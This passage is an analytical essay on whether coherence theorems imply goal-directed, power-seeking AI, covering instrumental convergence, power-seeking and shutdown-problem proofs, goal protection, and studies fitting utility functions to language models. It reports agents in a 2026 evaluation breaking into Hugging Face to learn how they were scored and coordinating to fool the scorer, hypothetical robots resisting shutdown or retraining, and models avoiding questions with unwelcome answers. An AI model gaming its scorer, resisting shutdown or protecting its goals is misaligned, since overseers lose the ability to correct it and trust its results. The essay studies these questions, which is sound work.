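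Her main point is that an incoherent agent can look coherent. She imagines an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is worse than the original one. An observer could say that the bot wanted exactly this series of deals, or that it enjoys agreeing with salespeople. But suppose the bot actually wants better memberships and wants to save money, and weighs these two preferences differently each time it compares two deals. Then it is wasting money it would rather keep, which gives it a reason to change. Its user and its developers have a similar reason to change it.

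She compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a chat, and the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their argument at some point and drive off.

Grace argues that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is indifferent between buying and not buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls. If it becomes more consistent, it will more likely settle on a price of about 12 than come to prefer an elaborate sequence of trades. It will also waste less, since an agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it achieves less than one that consistently does one or the other. She thinks few realistic agents would end up like Shah's twitching robot, because AI systems with anything like preferences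 will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money or points.

This argument needs the mentalist reading. If two bots made the same gym deals, a behaviorist who counts dispositions could tell them apart by offering them other deals. But she could say that one of them has conflicting motives that give it a reason to change only if she treated those motives as something more than its choices. Grace is not sure what should count as an internal preference. She suggests it may depend on whether something in the agent tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, which is close to Guala's idea of a disposition.

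She doesn't know how strong the pressure is. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so it can't always be overwhelming. She also doubts that an incoherent agent would necessarily want to reform. The fruit trader regarded every swap as an improvement, and its preferences don't determine whether it should change them or keep trading. If a system has no preferences at all, the argument may not apply to it directly, although its developers could still want to make it more consistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) cautiously reaches a similar conclusion, that there is some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goals, if the system is already at least slightly goal-directed.

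### The 2026 exchange

In a 2026 comment under the original post, Yudkowsky replied that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. Developers train AI systems in environments that grade the outcomes of their actions. A system that wastes money or energy by going in circles will get lower grades, and training will change it. A system could in theory prefer histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove such preferences. He thinks natural selection did something similar to animals, most of which behave in daily life as if they rank what they want.

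As evidence, he mentioned that in July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought systems with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too disorganized to do this. The break-in is good evidence that training can produce agents that pursue outcomes through many steps, but one can accept this and still deny that the axioms imply it.

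Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's argument makes two claims, first that the AI system cares about outcomes, and second that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes will be dangerous. The commenter took Shah's point to be that the second claim is not enough on its own. Training on outcomes is a legitimate argument for the first claim, but it rests on how developers build AI, not on coherence. The commenter expects powerful AI systems to care almost entirely about outcomes, but no theorem guarantees this, so there may be room to design systems that also care about how they achieve them.

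The same commenter described high school students who trade in a pretend stock market. They don't care how much pretend money they end up with, but they enjoy making prices match their favorite numbers. They would not mind that their trades left obvious opportunities for profit. Someone else objected that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to people who trade consistently. That is true if other traders want the money and the students have to stay solvent to keep playing. But then the pressure to trade consistently comes from competition for something everyone needs, and we would have to show that AI systems face such competition too.

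Shah had made a similar distinction. His post argued only against inferring goals from intelligence. He left open whether people would build goal-directed systems anyway, and later said they probably would. So he and Yudkowsky disagree more about how much the axioms support the prediction than about what future AI will be like. Shah needs only the behaviorist reading to show that the axioms add little support, because his robot's behavior fits a utility function whatever is going on inside it.

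Yudkowsky's reply can also start from behavior, because developers can grade outcomes without knowing what a system wants. But training covers only some situations. One system might get high grades because it cares about the outcomes and looks for ways to bring them about. Another might have learned which action works in each situation, as Hayden and Niv think monkeys often do when they choose between juices. In training, the two systems could make the same choices and waste equally little. If the usual way of getting a result stopped working, the first system would look for another way, while the second might go on doing what used to work.

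## What arguments about power seeking and shutdown need utility to be

Several well-known arguments about advanced AI predict what systems will do in situations unlike any in their training. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warned that unless a chess-playing robot was designed very carefully, it would stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources. A record of the robot's games would show none of this behavior, so the prediction has to come from an assumption about why the robot makes its moves.

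### Resources as a means to most goals

We can state the argument about resources in three premises:

1. The system has a goal and takes the actions that it expects to achieve it.
2. For almost any goal, having more resources would make success more likely.
3. A very capable system will recognize this.

The conclusion is that such a system will probably try to acquire resources, whatever its goal is. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the general idea instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, including survival, better technology and resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion site for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to driving, where people have different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. Bostrom thought that even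 modest goals could have this effect. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

Suppose the chess robot has won 10,000 games. Its record fits the goal of winning as many games as possible over the years, the goal of winning whatever game it is playing, or a table of moves with no goal at all. Only a robot with the long-term goal would have a reason to avoid being unplugged between games. So the first premise has to describe something that would influence the robot's choices about plugs and computers as well as its moves. The robot has to know enough about the world to see how a second computer would help its chess, but it doesn't have to represent the goal to itself.

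In 2024 the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objected that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, an AI system that only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would take longer if it stopped to gather resources. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also distinguishes the claim that something is useful from the claim that it is worth pursuing. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. If it means making success more likely, for example, we have to specify more likely than what. Money helps most people compared with having less money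 and everything else the same, but not always compared with what they could have done with the time spent earning it.

Gallow then asks what we should expect a perfectly rational agent to do if we know nothing about its desires. He assigns a random utility to each complete way the world could turn out, independently of the others. Given any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more than two acts, some become more likely than others, though when there are three, each still has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

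Gallow finds that such an agent tends to favor acts with more predictable results and acts that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can take a prize today or wait for one of four others, offered on the next four days. It will take today's prize only if that is the best of the five, so there is an 80% chance that it waits. But the tendency to keep choices open can also favor risking death. If the agent could either end a game by taking a safe option or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survived, this tendency would favor roulette. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources or to survive.

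One could reply that even if any two plans are equally likely to be best, most plans could begin with acquiring resources, because resources make more plans possible. Gallow accepted, in response to comments on a draft, that an agent is somewhat more likely to take a first step that many plans share. He added that such steps tend to leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which effect would be larger.

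Gallow's result also depends on how he describes outcomes. Every act leads to its own set of possible worlds, and each world gets its own random utility. This resembles the construction behind Shah's twitching robot. A goal such as winning chess games, by contrast, ignores most differences between worlds, which is why the same resources can help to achieve it in many situations. When commenters questioned his random desires, Gallow asked which distribution they would use instead. Answering him requires knowing what kinds of goals training tends to produce.

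### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, approached the question mathematically. They define an agent's power in a given state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent cannot affect. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

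They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which someone can shut down or destroy the agent have these symmetries. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates what "most" means with the video game Pac-Man. The game has three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. Of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, four give the highest utility to an ending in which he survives.

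As an argument about AI, this has four premises:

1. An advanced system will be in an environment where more outcomes are open to it if it keeps running.
2. In such environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep running.
3. The system will act at least roughly optimally for some reward function.
4. Its training will not favor the unusual reward functions for which shutting down is optimal.

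The theorem supports the second premise, given the right symmetries. The proof doesn't require the agent to contain a reward function, so a behaviorist can accept it. But the last two premises are about a real system. If a program has dodged every ghost so far, its behavior is optimal for many reward functions that differ on the next level. We can't learn by counting them which one will describe its behavior there.

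The count also depends on which endings we treat as different. If Pac-Man could choose to be killed by a red, a blue or a pink ghost, and we counted these as three endings, death would be best for three fifths of the ways to assign different utilities to the five endings. Someone using the theorem to predict behavior has to justify how they describe the outcomes as well as their assumption that the agent acts optimally.

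Turner and Tadepalli show that the way an agent chooses need only be "retargetable", not optimal. Roughly, this means that for every setting of its parameters that leads to death, certain changes to the setting lead to survival. In one of their examples, the parameter is a number from 1 to 6 and the agent walks into the ghost only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings lead to survival. In another, the agent picks one of the three endings at random, so it survives two times out of three.

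These rules have nothing that a mentalist would call a preference for surviving, so the tendency that the result describes across many settings doesn't seem to require preferences either. The result doesn't show that a single agent would persist without them. A program that chooses at random won't look for another way out when someone blocks its path, and people worry about advanced AI because they expect it to look for one. Turner and Tadepalli say that they are speculating when they suggest that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable and could eventually produce agents that seek power over people.

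### Reward in training

In the theorem, a reward function describes what an optimal agent pursues. During training, however, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the agent. One common family of methods, called policy gradients, works roughly like this:

change in the parameters = step size × reward × the direction that makes the action just taken more likely

A high reward makes similar actions more likely in the future. The agent does not have to observe the reward or represent it, and after training it can keep acting without anyone calculating rewards. Turner and Tadepalli summarize a 2022 argument by Turner that this kind of training therefore need not produce an agent whose behavior is best understood as optimizing the reward. The reward changes how the agent behaves in new situations, but does not guarantee that the agent will pursue reward in them.

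Suppose developers reward the chess robot each time it wins, and a register in its memory counts the wins. The robot might end up wanting to win, wanting the number in the register to be high, or having good chess habits and no goal. If it cannot change the register directly during training, it may play the same moves in all three cases. As Omohundro described, a robot that wanted a high number could later increase it without playing chess, whereas a robot that wanted to win real games would gain nothing by doing so.

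So we can't find a trained system's utilities by reading the reward function that its developers wrote. The theorem describes how an agent optimal for that function would behave, but the trained system may have come to pursue something else, or nothing at all. Turner's argument does not rule out that training sometimes produces an agent that wants reward, but to find out whether it has done so in a given system, we need to examine that system rather than the code that calculated its rewards.

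### Protecting a goal from change

The argument that AI systems will protect their goals has these premises:

1. The system has a goal that concerns the future.
2. It expects that if someone changed this goal, it would do less to achieve it.
3. It decides whether to allow the change according to the goal it has now.

The system therefore has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thinks this reason is in a sense more fundamental than the reason to survive, because software can copy itself exactly, and a copy with the same goal could carry on the work. He also lists exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal to make a promise credible, or to free the storage taken up by a complicated one. It might also have goals about its own goals, like someone who wants to become more compassionate.

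Gallow's calculation supports the argument in simple cases. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change its desires and then certainly choose A. The three possible results are keeping its desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting A. If the agent's utilities for these results are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent has a two in three chance of keeping its desires in the best result.

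*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it afterwards, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. This is a serious objection to the claim that giving up a goal is irrational, but a weaker one to the prediction that agents will preserve their goals. An agent decides whether to give up a goal while it still has it, and the goal may influence that decision.

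The argument that a robot would resist changes to its goal requires more of the robot than the argument about resources. If nobody has ever tried to change its goal, its past choices include no example of how it would respond. An agent can also want something without trying to keep wanting it, as a cat wants food but makes no effort to protect its appetite. To have a reason to protect its goal of winning at chess, the robot has to foresee how it would behave with a different goal.

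Omohundro went further and called it "critical" that the utility function be explicitly represented, so that later versions of the system would serve the same goals. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement of his view, systems spread copies of themselves as protection but still try to preserve the original, because each is more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of any other system's. Bostrom assumes less, saying only that an agent's motivations may need to be "functionally integrated" with the way it makes decisions, which is close to what functionalists say about preferences.

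The weaker assumption seems sufficient as long as the agent can predict its own behavior. A mother would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about her children because she could foresee that she would neglect them. She would not need a list of everything she values to make that choice, let alone a number for each item.

### The shutdown problem

In 2015 the AI researcher Nate Soares and his colleagues described how hard it is to build a capable system that lets people shut it down. Thornley made the problem more precise in a 2024 paper. He asked for a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that systems whose preferences meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to influence whether someone presses the button, even when they must give something up to do so. The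 more a system cares about the distant future, the more it will give up.

A simplified version of the argument has three premises:

1. The system's preferences are complete and transitive.
2. It cares how much it achieves while it is running.
3. It can influence whether someone presses the button.

Suppose a parcel-sorting robot is indifferent between a day when someone presses its shutdown button at noon, after 100 parcels, and a full day with 200 parcels. It prefers a full day with 201 parcels to one with 200, so by transitivity it must also prefer the full day with 201 to the shutdown. It will therefore give up something to stop people from pressing the button when it expects to sort 201 parcels that day, and to make them press it when it expects to sort only 199.

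Thornley's proposed solution is to make the robot's preferences incomplete, like those of the Fabergé egg's owner. The robot would have no preference between a noon shutdown and a full day, whether the full day brought 199, 200 or 201 parcels, but would still prefer more parcels to fewer on full days. It would then have no reason to give up anything to influence the button.

Because the proof concerns preferences between options, a behaviorist can interpret it as a proof about choices. We could test for the missing preference by offering the robot ways to influence the button and seeing whether it ever uses them to sort a few more parcels. Without such a test, its record of sorting parcels is no evidence of what it would do about the button.

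A robot can pass the test for different reasons. It may lack the preference, or it may leave the button alone because it has learned that people retrain robots that touch it. Bostrom warned about the second case, in which an agent cooperates only as a means to its goal and could change its behavior as soon as cooperation no longer helps. To predict what the robot would do when nobody could retrain it, we need to know why it left the button alone. The robot could interfere without representing its own goal, as long as it foresaw that fewer parcels get sorted after someone presses the button.

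### What each argument requires

The table shows what each argument needs in order to predict the behavior of a real system.

| Argument | Are past choices enough? | Must something cause choices in new situations? | Must the agent represent its own goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource seeking | No | Yes | No |
| Power-seeking theorem | No | Yes, though not for the proof | No |
| Goal protection | No | Yes | Partly: it must foresee how it would act with another goal |
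| Shutdown problem | No | Yes, though not for the proof | No |

Past choices are never enough to support these arguments, because each argument predicts behavior in a situation the system may never have met, and any record of choices fits different goals that would lead to different choices there. The two proofs don't need utility to cause behavior, because they start from a reward function or a set of preferences and derive what would be optimal. To apply them to a robot, we need a reason to think that the same function or preferences will still describe its behavior in new situations.

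None of the arguments requires the system to represent a utility function explicitly. Even Omohundro's doesn't, because on his account the system has goals before it writes a utility function.

### Whether dispositions are enough

A behaviorist can dispute the "yes" entries by counting as behavior everything the agent would do, not only what it has done. Suppose the chess robot changes its opening when an opponent has prepared for the usual one, switches to a spare camera when the first one breaks, and finds another power supply when a cable comes loose. It reliably reaches the same outcome despite different obstacles, and a person reaching for the plug is one more obstacle. Without saying anything about the robot's inner states, we can predict that it will resist.

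She can separate the robot's possible goals in the same way. A robot that wants to win only the current game would let someone unplug it afterwards, while one that wants many future wins would not. These are different dispositions even if nobody has tested them. The danger also depends only on what the robot would do. If it would fight to stay on, it is equally dangerous whether or not anything inside it counts as a preference.

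This answer explains what would make the predictions true, but it explains less well why we should believe them in advance. If we already know that the robot is disposed to resist the person at the plug, we don't need an argument to show that it will. Otherwise, we need a reason to infer this disposition from the ones we know about. A lookup table would give us no such reason, because each entry is independent of the rest. The inference is reasonable to the extent that the same thing in the robot produces all these responses. The behaviorist could instead rely on experience, since people and animals that overcome many obstacles usually try to overcome the next one. But we have much less experience with new kinds of AI system.

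The cause of the robot's resistance also matters to anyone who wants to change the robot. Suppose developers train it not to resist when someone reaches for the plug. That might solve the problem if resisting was a separate habit, but if the robot resisted because it wanted to win future games, it might leave the plug alone and copy itself to another machine. A behaviorist could count the robot's responses to every possible kind of training among its dispositions, but in practice nobody could work out those responses without a theory of what produces its behavior.

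### What OpenAI's agents wanted

The Hugging Face break-in that Yudkowsky cited is a real case in which investigators tried to infer a motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 700 agents that took part. METR, which evaluates AI systems, could examine the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. It concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, not to steal the answers.

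Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They had worked out the answer they needed to submit, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not included such a check, so they could have gotten full marks by submitting the answer. As with Sam and the wasabi, their behavior makes little sense without this false belief.

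METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 of OpenAI's agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classification, which allowed several motives per agent, found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR cautions that its researchers had no time to check these results in detail and that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

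The record of actions shows that the agents joined the attack. That fits a wish to learn about the scorer, a wish for answers or a habit of doing what other agents do. These explanations make different predictions:

- If OpenAI had told the agents exactly how it would score them, those that wanted this information would have lost their main reason to join. Those that were following others might have joined anyway.
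- If the agents had known that Hugging Face held no answers, those interested in the scorer would still have had a reason to join.
- In a later test with the scoring details stored somewhere else, agents that wanted to know how they were scored would probably look there.

Nobody ran these experiments, but one agent's behavior provides some evidence. It had coordinated much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer, and it hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. When the agents it had assigned to look for a connection found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. METR notes that this agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of resources.

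METR used the agents' written reasoning to explain their actions and to choose between motives that fit the same actions. A behaviorist could count the reasoning itself as behavior, but using it this way makes sense only if it helped to produce the actions or reflected whatever did. Gul and Pesendorfer's rule that only choices count as evidence would have excluded the written reasoning.

The motive resembles what training rewards, because an agent that learns how the scorer works can get a higher score. This is compatible with Turner's argument, since Turner accepts that training may sometimes make an agent care about its score. METR did not investigate how the agents' behavior arose in training, so its findings do not show that training made these agents care about their scores.

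The case also provides mixed evidence for instrumental convergence. METR classified 66 of the 100 agents as having a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted. But some agents risked their own chance of success, or ended their runs, to get information for the others. One agent with a very large remaining budget at first objected that stopping early would forfeit its chance, but then agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

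Shortly before it had to submit its work, another agent considered running an experiment on the scorer. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and that the risk of ruining its own task was perhaps more than 20%. It then gave up the idea. This looks like a rough comparison of expected utilities, but we can't tell from the agent's words alone whether the comparison produced the decision, or whether anything in the model corresponds to those utilities.

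## Utility functions fitted to language models

We can learn little about an agent's utilities from a few lines of its reasoning. But a language model can make thousands of choices in an afternoon, and researchers have estimated utility functions from these choices. They mostly use methods that psychologists and economists developed for people, whose choices also vary from one occasion to the next.

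### How to fit a utility function

A language model that is offered the same two options repeatedly will often not choose the same one every time. No ordinary utility function fits such choices exactly, because an agent that always maximizes utility picks the better option every time. A random utility model accounts for the variation by adding a random amount to each option's utility at each choice. The agent takes the option with the higher total, so it usually picks the better one, but it picks the worse one more often when their utilities are close.

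In the logistic version, the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j))))

This is Boltzmann rationality for two options, with β set to 1, so a gap of 1 again gives a probability of about 73%. Researchers often report the gaps in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, in which every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A gap of 600 points therefore gives odds of 10^1.5 to 1, or about 32 to 1, which is a probability of about 97%.

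Researchers collect a model's choices between many pairs of options and find the utilities that make those choices most likely. They then test the utilities on choices they left out of the fitting. Suppose a model picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each pair then differs in utility by 1, so A and C should differ by 2, and the formula predicts that the model will pick A over C 88% of the time. If it picks A only half the time, no utilities fit all three results.

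A good fit is informative, unlike the utility function that Shah's twitching robot maximizes. A function of that kind can be constructed for any behavior. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 options, and if 500 numbers predict most of the choices, they describe those choices more briefly than a list would. This makes the pattern real by Dennett's standard. But the fit doesn't show what produces the pattern, and a lookup table could produce the same choices. The fit also depends on which differences the researcher decides to ignore, such as the order of the options.

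The gaps between fitted utilities also differ in meaning from von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which come from choices between gambles. The fitted gaps reflect how reliably the agent chooses one option over another. Someone offered $11 or $10 will take the $11 nearly every time, so the fitted gap will be large even if she hardly cares about the extra dollar.

### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to 23 language models. Newer models are now far more capable than the best of these, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated most questions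 ten times and reversed the order of the options.

One random utility model fitted to language models uses normal distributions instead of the logistic formula. It gives each outcome a mean utility and a variance, so it can represent a language model whose choices are consistent about some outcomes and erratic about others.

The utilities predicted held-out choices better for more capable models. Those models also chose more decisively, and their preferences contained fewer cycles. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of these sets.

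Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether the utilities behaved like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They treated a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, as one more outcome, and compared its fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The two were closer in more capable models, even when the model had to supply the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by the chances the model gave them. The fitting procedure doesn't guarantee this match, so it is some of the best evidence that the numbers capture more than how reliably a model answers.

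They also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

### What the models seemed to value

Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing people from one country more than people from another.

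To calculate these exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of each number N of lives in a country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same a, one life in the first is worth ten in the second when their values of b differ by 2.3 times a, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. The rate therefore depends heavily on a, which measures how much the model responds to the number of lives. When a is 1, a rate of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3 in b, but when a is 0.1, a difference of 0.23 is enough. A model that hardly distinguishes between one death and a hundred will have extreme exchange rates even if it favors one country only slightly. The curves fitted GPT-4o's utilities closely, but a rate of ten to one could still reflect indifference to the number of lives as much as a strong bias.

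More capable models also gave lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, and to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. Someone who thinks AI systems will protect their goals would expect the second result, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

### Utilities in the activations

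Mazeika and colleagues also looked inside the models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted to predict some quantity. The researchers gave the models one outcome at a time and trained probes to predict the mean and variance of its utility. In larger models, the probes predicted held-out choices nearly as accurately as utilities fitted directly to the choices did. Probes on later layers did better than probes on earlier ones.

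The probes worked from a single outcome, before the model had anything to compare it with. So a large model computes something about each outcome that is enough to rank it against the others. This result is more informative than the good fit alone, because a table with a separate entry for each pair would not contain such information about individual outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models contain representations of utility, and compare them with those that neuroscientists have found in animals. Hayden and Niv's objection to the monkey experiments applies here too. The activations might reflect how pleasant an outcome sounds, for example, and a probe could detect this even if the model didn't use it to choose. To find out whether the model does use it, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the choices changed.

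### Order, statements and better outcomes

When a model has no clear favorite, it often gives the same letter with the options in either order. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to pick a letter. When they raised the sum to $10,000, GPT-4o chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. Averaging over the two orders also made the utilities predict held-out choices better in many models.

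This convincingly explains the car. But averaging gives the same result for a model that always answers "A" as for one that tosses a coin, and an agent that acts on its first answer does no averaging. If an agent booking hotels slightly favors whichever one is listed first, its choice will depend partly on the order of the listings.

A second complaint is that the models only stated preferences. Nobody received a car because of a model's answer, and no model gave anything up. The question about the painting has the same problem, since naming a painting is also just an answer. At most, it shows that a model's answers to open questions often agree with its multiple-choice answers.

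Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that the fit covers only a fixed list of outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. Human validators had some of these sets revised, and the team kept 100 sets in which another model, GPT-5.5, reliably agreed on the order. They had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison with another outcome if it chose each version at least as often as any worse one.

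The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The models did much better when they could reason before answering. But the largest was less consistent than the middle-sized one, which casts doubt on the claim that coherence simply grows with capability.

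The scores make the models look more erratic than they are, because the test is strict. Each comparison has six steps from one version to the next. If each step independently had a 5% chance of going the wrong way, a model would pass only 74% of the time, which is about what GPT-5.4 Mini scored with reasoning. Nano's score without reasoning corresponds to an error rate of about 20% per step. A model with consistent but unusual values could also fail, since GPT-5.5 helped decide what counted as better. Even so, utilities that fit 500 outcomes well are evidently a poor guide to slightly different outcomes, at least when the model answers without reasoning.

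### Choosing a task and then doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) went beyond stated preferences by requiring 20 models to perform the tasks they chose. Each model named its choice on the first line of its response and then started the task.

In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the researchers compared tasks that required equally long responses, so they were not simply avoiding long answers. The difference was larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among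 the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58, which was not statistically significant, among the nine that don't.

The second experiment used 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 artificial "leisure" questions. The researchers created the leisure questions by letting models write on any topic, then having another model write a question that might prompt a similar text. For instance, an essay on fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special. Nearly every model chose leisure questions more often than any other kind. All 20 models tended to avoid requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments. The gap between a model's most and least preferred kinds was typically over 600 Elo points.

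The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The effect was −310 Elo points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the bad news instead of flattering anyone. They relied on each model's own ratings of the questions, and the 20 models' ratings agreed only moderately. The models may also have been avoiding something else that such questions have in common.

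In the third experiment, models chose between work tasks from different industries. They tended to favor professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. The researchers stopped each response after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

Wang and colleagues compare their method with experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. The comparison holds only if doing a task matters to the model. A person who hates sorting has a reason to avoid a longer list, but a model has no such reason unless something in it plays the role of disliking the work. The researchers don't need to settle whether anything does, because they define preferences as dispositions to choose. On that definition, the experiments show that the models prefer less tedium.

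The choice of definition also matters for the leisure questions. Perhaps a model writes about fungi when it is free to, and picks the question about fungi when it has a choice, because that is the kind of text it is most likely to produce. A mentalist would see this as a rival to the explanation that the model likes such topics, whereas a behaviorist would say that a stable tendency to choose such questions is a preference for them.

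### Position and cycles

Wang and colleagues accounted for the order of the options by adding a constant, α, to the gap between the utilities of the first and second options, so that a positive α favors whichever comes first. For the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had an α of 964 Elo points, which means the odds of it choosing the first of two equally attractive tasks were 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points toward the second task. The biases also varied between experiments. DeepSeek V3 strongly favored the second question in the Quora experiment but had almost no bias with the work tasks. Biases were generally smaller in models that reason before answering.

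The fitted utilities exclude this constant, but the researchers counted cycles in the original choices. Because the options were in random order, a model that always took the first one would produce as many cycles as a model that chose at random. So cycles could become rarer in more capable models just because position affected their choices less.

For the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. When the researchers left out the models with the strongest position biases, it weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. For the work tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which is not distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for predicting whether someone could exploit a model. But to explain the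 trend, we need to know whether capable models have more consistent values or are only less affected by the order of the options.

### Scores as utilities

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The probability of producing a token is proportional to exp(score / temperature), where temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule is exactly a logistic random utility model, with the scores as utilities. Economists have to estimate a person's utilities from her choices, but anyone can read a model's scores directly if its weights are public.

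The proof applies to every token a model produces, so it doesn't show that language models store utilities, which the explicit-representation reading requires. After the words "The capital of France is", "Paris" has a much higher score than "Lyon", but nobody would infer that the model prefers Paris. The scores for "A" and "B" are evidence of a preference only if they follow the options when the labels change and are consistent across different choices. Buchanan and Foster tested this with 12 models, which had to choose between investment portfolios in a single token, without reasoning first.

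When one portfolio had both a higher expected return and less risk, every model favored it. Preference cycles were rare in most models. The failures came from irrelevant features. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favored one label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed how strongly the models favored one of the original two. Under the logistic formula, it should not change those odds, because they depend only on the utilities of the original two. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored about 0.5 on this test, which corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. Hausman listed context independence among the assumptions economists make about preferences. These models violate it more in how strongly they prefer an option than in which option they prefer.

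To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the function

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

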